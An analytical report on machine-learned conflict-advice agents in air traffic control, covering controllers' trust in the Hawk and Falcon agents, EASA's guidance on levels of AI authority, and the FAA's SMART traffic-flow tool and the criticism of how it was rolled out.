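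The circles helped controllers find the cause of a questionable decision. Hawk had marked one aircraft, TomJet, as relevant because a faster aircraft was behind it. The controllers disagreed, noting that "the catch up speed is 12 knots, which is basically nothing". At that speed, a gap of 10 nm would take 25 minutes to shrink to 5 nm. The display showed that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups, which would have been hard to work out from its clearances alone.

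Some of Hawk's decisions still puzzled the controllers. For example, it kept giving headings to one aircraft that they thought could safely return to its own navigation. Still, they generally found Hawk easier to read than Falcon. They saw the value of Falcon's complete plans, but one controller said "it is a lot to interpret". Falcon's plans are more complicated and the display also showed more of them, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the planning method and how much from the display.

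Understanding an agent did not necessarily make the controllers trust it. They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, even when the aircraft were safe. One described becoming "a lot more negative" as an agent repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. Much like examiners, the controllers expected an agent to act early and avoid unnecessary instructions as well as keep aircraft apart.

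Examiners found that Hawk had failed to ensure separation in some situations, while the controllers who watched it thought it too cautious in another. Making Hawk leave more space everywhere might address the examiners' concern but would lead to more unnecessary interventions. A single safety margin is therefore unlikely to be enough, and Hawk needs to recognise which situations call for extra caution.

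These findings are preliminary and qualitative. Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part, and they did not compare the displays with a version that lacked the circles and plans. The findings can show how some controllers reasoned about the agents, but not how common those reactions are. The controllers were also only watching and had time to discuss what they saw, whereas a controller responsible for live traffic might have no time to investigate why TomJet had a circle around it.

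### How trust grows at work

Controllers already work with imperfect tools. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how controllers learn to trust these tools. The researchers observed work in two British operations rooms and in training simulators, and held discussions averaging about an hour with 12 controllers and with instructors.

Controllers work in a "watch", a group that shares the same shifts. They learn how far to trust one another's skills by working together, and they exchange tips about their tools. Different watches use the same equipment in different ways. This is a problem for any system that imitates "the group", because even one centre may contain several groups.

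The controllers described trusting a tool more in some areas than in others. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed for a climbing aircraft were not real, and that controllers had to become good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another thought that 90 percent of a tool's output was right and had learned where to be careful with the rest. Both figures are the controllers' impressions. Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge of a tool's strong and weak areas its "trust contours", and argue that an imperfect AI tool can still be useful if controllers can learn its contours.

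Suppose a tool makes 100 predictions and 10 are wrong. If all the errors fall among 20 predictions of a recognisable kind, such as those for climbing aircraft, a controller can check those 20 and rely on the other 80. If the errors are scattered at random, the controller has to check all 100 to catch them. A slightly less accurate tool with predictable errors could therefore be safer to work with than a more accurate one with random errors.

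A display such as the circles around relevant aircraft could help controllers learn these patterns faster. Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), an article by a social scientist on the project, quotes one controller who was interested in an agent that made suggestions, "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea". Another recalled that controllers were nervous when short-term conflict alert was introduced, but soon gained confidence in it and learned the few situations where it was wrong. The TAPAS planners also came to trust an unexplained algorithm by using it. Explanations may matter most at the start, before controllers have enough experience to judge a tool by its results.

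That experience can go out of date. Hawk's developers changed its planning rules between January and August 2025, so a controller who had learned the first version's weaknesses would have had to relearn some of them. Frequent updates could make an agent more competent on average but its remaining mistakes harder to anticipate. Controllers would need to know what had changed, and preferably to practise with the new version before using it on live traffic.

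The Bluebird team wants to test an agent on real traffic without letting it control any aircraft. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes this as a live shadow trial, and Aerospace America reported that the partners planned it for 2026. The agent would receive live information about a sector while human controllers ran it, and the researchers could compare the agent's decisions with the controllers'. The trial could reveal weaknesses that the invented Medway sector does not expose. To find out whether controllers would catch the agent's mistakes, the researchers would also have to show them its proposals, including some bad ones. It would be safer to do this by replaying the recorded traffic in a simulator.

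## EASA's guidance and the FAA's SMART: putting advice into service

Regulators will want evidence that machine-learned advice is safe before controllers use it with live traffic. EASA has published guidance on the evidence it expects in Europe but is still preparing binding rules. In the United States, the FAA put an AI advisory system named SMART into service in September 2026. SMART plans traffic flow and, unlike the conflict advisers in the experiments, is not used to separate aircraft.

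### Levels of authority

In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA sorts systems by how much authority they have. The examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from EASA.

| Level | Role of the system | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to the information a person has | A display that colours converging aircraft |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | An advisory that the controller reads, then speaks to the pilot |
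| 2A | Cooperates: does set tasks under a person's oversight | A tool that hands aircraft over to the next sector |
| 2B | Collaborates: works towards a shared goal and can redivide the tasks | A tool that takes on more conflicts when the controller is busy |
| 3A | Decides and acts while a person safeguards it | An agent running a quiet sector with a controller on call |
| 3B | Decides and acts unsupervised | An agent running a sector alone |

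A later paper, which EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, adds a Level 0 for automation that gathers and analyses information without a direct user or any link to a decision.

At Level 1, the person makes every decision and carries out every action. For conflict advice, the only difference from Level 2 may therefore be how the instruction reaches the pilot. If a controller approves "turn A right 15 degrees" and speaks it to the pilot, the tool is at Level 1B. The tool arguably belongs at Level 2 if the controller clicks a button and the system sends the instruction, as in MAHALO, because the system has then carried out the action. At Level 3 the system has full authority, and EASA accepts that this will raise new questions about who is accountable.

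The levels do not depend on whose habits the advice follows, so personal, group and optimised advice could all be at Level 1B. The training method did affect when the guidance began to cover each kind. The 2024 paper deals mainly with supervised learning, which imitators use, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA added it in June 2026, in a proposed new issue. EASA has been widening the guidance in steps, and the order does not imply a preference for imitation.

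EASA also limits how critical a learned component may be. Software for air traffic management has four assurance levels, with level 1 the strictest. For now, EASA will accept supervised learning only at levels 3 and 4, and unsupervised learning only at level 4. A conflict adviser might stay within that limit if its developer could show that controllers would catch its mistakes, but the experiments with failing aids suggest this would be hard.

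### Explanation, override and over-reliance

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". Engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need a detailed account of the system's inner workings, while controllers and pilots need explanations suited to the work they are doing. The definition allows for the preferences of both the TAPAS controllers, who wanted very little on the screen during a conflict, and the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed, who wanted reasons available for a later report.

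EASA's list of purposes for explanations is less satisfactory. For developers and investigators, the purposes include finding errors and regions where the model performs poorly. For the people using the system, EASA lists only building trust, anticipating what the system will do and understanding its actions. It omits helping users to spot bad advice, which can mean trusting the system less.

The override requirement is clearer. At Level 2, the user must keep full oversight and be able to override the system at any time. EASA adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask developers whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. This is a better question than whether an override exists. In the experiment by Bowden and colleagues, people could have stepped in when the highlighting failed, but many never noticed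 the conflict.

In its proposed rules, EASA moves over-reliance out of the ethics assessment and treats it as a human-factors problem, as Waller shows in the slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The slides also list as risks the loss of skills, which had worried the TAPAS controllers, and gaps in competence. EASA expects organisations to adapt their training to AI.

EASA recognises that people may trust a system too much or too little, but its 2026 paper does not set an acceptable limit for either. A developer could meet a general requirement to address over-reliance with a training course and a warning in the manual, but a stricter authority could ask for an experiment in which the tool fails unexpectedly.

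### Tuning advice to one person

The questions that EASA suggests authorities ask developers cover the system's purpose, data, safety, human role and monitoring after it enters service, but not whether it gives different people different advice. According to the 2024 paper, the right level of explanation depends on the user's expertise, but this means fitting explanations to a role, such as controller or engineer. Collaboration at Level 2B also includes adjusting strategies and the division of tasks in real time, which doesn't amount to learning an individual controller's preferences, such as passing one aircraft behind another.

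The general requirements would still make personal models hard to approve. Developers have to show that their training data are complete and representative of the system's operating conditions, and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. MAHALO's 36 solutions per controller were too few even to train a reliable network. A centre with 300 controllers would also need evidence for 300 models, and more evidence whenever one of them changed.

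An adjustable separation margin would be much easier to assess. If controllers could choose any whole number from 6 to 10 nm, the developer would have one program to test at five settings. Records of how a named controller solves conflicts could be sensitive, and personal data privacy is one of the ethics topics on Waller's slides. A margin that the controller types in also avoids most of that problem.

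### Where the European rules stand

Developers can use EASA's non-binding 2024 guidance to see what the agency is likely to expect and to prepare for approval while there are no formal rules.

EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It presents them as detailed specifications that respond to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2). According to a summary on the website 120magl, one specification would require explanations for users, support for shared situational awareness and provisions for managing errors. The site gives its own example of a conflict adviser that must explain its reasoning and let controllers override it instantly. Requiring a full explanation with every advisory would conflict with what controllers have asked for, but a "Why?" button might satisfy both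 the specification and the controllers.

Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. By September, EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. EASA lists regulations on controllers' licences, air traffic management and ground equipment among those affected, so this proposal may matter more to controllers than the first.

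The proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment until 12 August, covers reinforcement learning and Level 3. It is also guidance and would not by itself make either one legal or illegal.

### Conflict advice in live use

Waller's slides include conflict detection and resolution among the uses of machine learning in air traffic management. The two air traffic examples EASA works through in its 2024 paper are more modest. One predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend, and the other helps space out arriving aircraft.

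Better climb predictions could still improve conflict advice. Suppose a probe assumes that an aircraft will climb at 2,000 feet per minute, but it climbs at only 1,500. After four minutes the prediction is wrong by 2,000 feet, twice the usual vertical separation minimum. The probe could warn of a conflict that will never happen or miss one that will. The British controllers whom Procter and Rouncefield studied complained of spurious conflicts, particularly for climbing aircraft. A learned prediction could reduce spurious conflicts without proposing any manoeuvre, so nobody would have to decide whose style to follow.

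The Maastricht centre's display is in live use, but it leaves the choice of heading to controllers. Project Bluebird's agent would only shadow live traffic, and MUFASA, MAHALO and TAPAS stayed in simulators. There appear to be no published acceptance rates for machine-learned resolution advice on live traffic. Acceptance rates from simulators are a poor substitute, because a controller in a simulator risks nothing by accepting an odd but safe manoeuvre, but at work would have to explain it to a pilot and perhaps to a supervisor.

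### What SMART recommends

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing, to forecast where there will be more flights than the system can handle. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reported that the FAA began using it around Washington on 21 September 2026, starting with the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. On 10 November the FAA announced that it would use SMART in the airspace of all 22 en-route centres.

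The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* says that the system identifies "potential conflicts before they occur". These are mainly clashes between schedules, weather and capacity, so the wording can mislead readers who know the usual meaning of "conflict" in air traffic control. The fact sheet calls SMART a planning layer and says controllers remain responsible for separation.

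Suppose 35 flights plan to cross a sector between 4 and 5 p.m., but a thunderstorm is forecast to reduce its capacity to 25. SMART might recommend later departures for some flights and different routes for others, to keep ten of them out of the sector during that hour. It would not tell the controller how to turn one aircraft away from another. If the forecast were wrong, the controller could face too much traffic, which might make separation mistakes more likely, but the controller would still make the separation decisions.

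SMART's recommendations are optimised, in the sense used for conflict advice. The FAA wants efficient routes and departure times, and the recommendations are not modelled on any controller's habits. EASA's levels do not apply in the United States, but SMART would probably count as Level 1B, because people decide whether to act on its recommendations.

### Who reviews the advice

According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The center forwards them to individual facilities, where local management decides whether to carry them out.

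In other accounts, controllers make the final decision. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, quotes a New York Times report that controllers can choose to "heed or ignore" the recommendations. This matters because, if managers decide, a controller may have to handle a flight that was rerouted without the controller's input.

Several reviewers do not guarantee several independent checks. The specialists in Washington know the national situation, while the facility's managers know their own airspace and staff. If the managers assume that the specialists have checked the plan, and the specialists expect the managers to object to anything unworkable, both groups could let a bad recommendation through. However, SMART works hours or days ahead, so the reviewers have time to study its reasons, which a controller with two minutes does not.

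TAPAS's planners wanted assurance that their program did not favour particular airlines, and the same concern applies to SMART. Its developer, Air Space Intelligence, also supplies airlines, according to a statement by its chief executive in the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). This is a good reason to publish how reroutes and delays are distributed among airlines, though it is not evidence of favouritism.

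### What 180 flights can show

The FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights in the 50 days between its launch and 10 November, which is fewer than four a day. It says the changes saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, which comes to 30 hours of flying time in total.

These figures cover only the rerouted flights. Suppose ten reroutes save 10 minutes each, but the extra traffic on the new route delays 30 other flights by 4 minutes each. The rerouted flights save 100 minutes in total and the others lose 120, yet the average saving per rerouted flight is still 10 minutes. The published average also does not show how many of the 180 reroutes the FAA's traffic managers would have found without SMART.

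The figures also don't show whether people trust SMART, or trust it too much. To calculate an acceptance rate, the FAA would need to know how many recommendations facilities declined. Testing for over-reliance would require some bad recommendations and a count of how many of them the reviewers stopped. The figures don't cover effects on controllers' workload or on losses of separation either. The FAA could learn more by using SMART on some days but not on other, comparable days, then comparing delays across all flights in the area.

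### Controllers' part in the design

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, says it had no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026), an aggregator's report. By contrast, the head of the airlines' trade association said in the FAA's June press release announcing the contract that airlines were "coordinating closely" with the agency.

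The FAA awarded the contract for SMART to Air Space Intelligence on 22 June, and the system was in use 13 weeks later, which left little time for consultation after the award. The 12-year contract, worth $875 million, also covers a new data system for the command center. The company's chief executive described the technology as commercially proven, which may explain the speed. This description also suggests that much of the design already existed, so controllers would have needed a role in choosing the product to influence its design.

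On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the initial rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. Ryan reports that they also wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before it went nationwide. If those 90 days began at launch, they would end on 20 December, and the national expansion came on day 50. House Democrats have separately asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the rollout, according to BigGo Finance.

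The FAA replies that its specialists validate the recommendations and that SMART "cannot be used to replace the critical role air traffic controllers play". This addresses the fear of replacement, but the lawmakers had asked about testing and training. Ryan notes that the November announcement did not answer those questions.

Controllers in TAPAS and in the FAA's own test of resolution advisories found faults that the designers had missed, in advice that could look sound in the data but be awkward or impossible to use. The FAA could argue that controllers are not SMART's main users, since specialists and managers handle the recommendations first. A lack of consultation doesn't prove that the tool is unsafe. But a reroute that looks efficient nationally could still send flights into a sector just as its controllers are busiest with something the 200 data streams do not capture.
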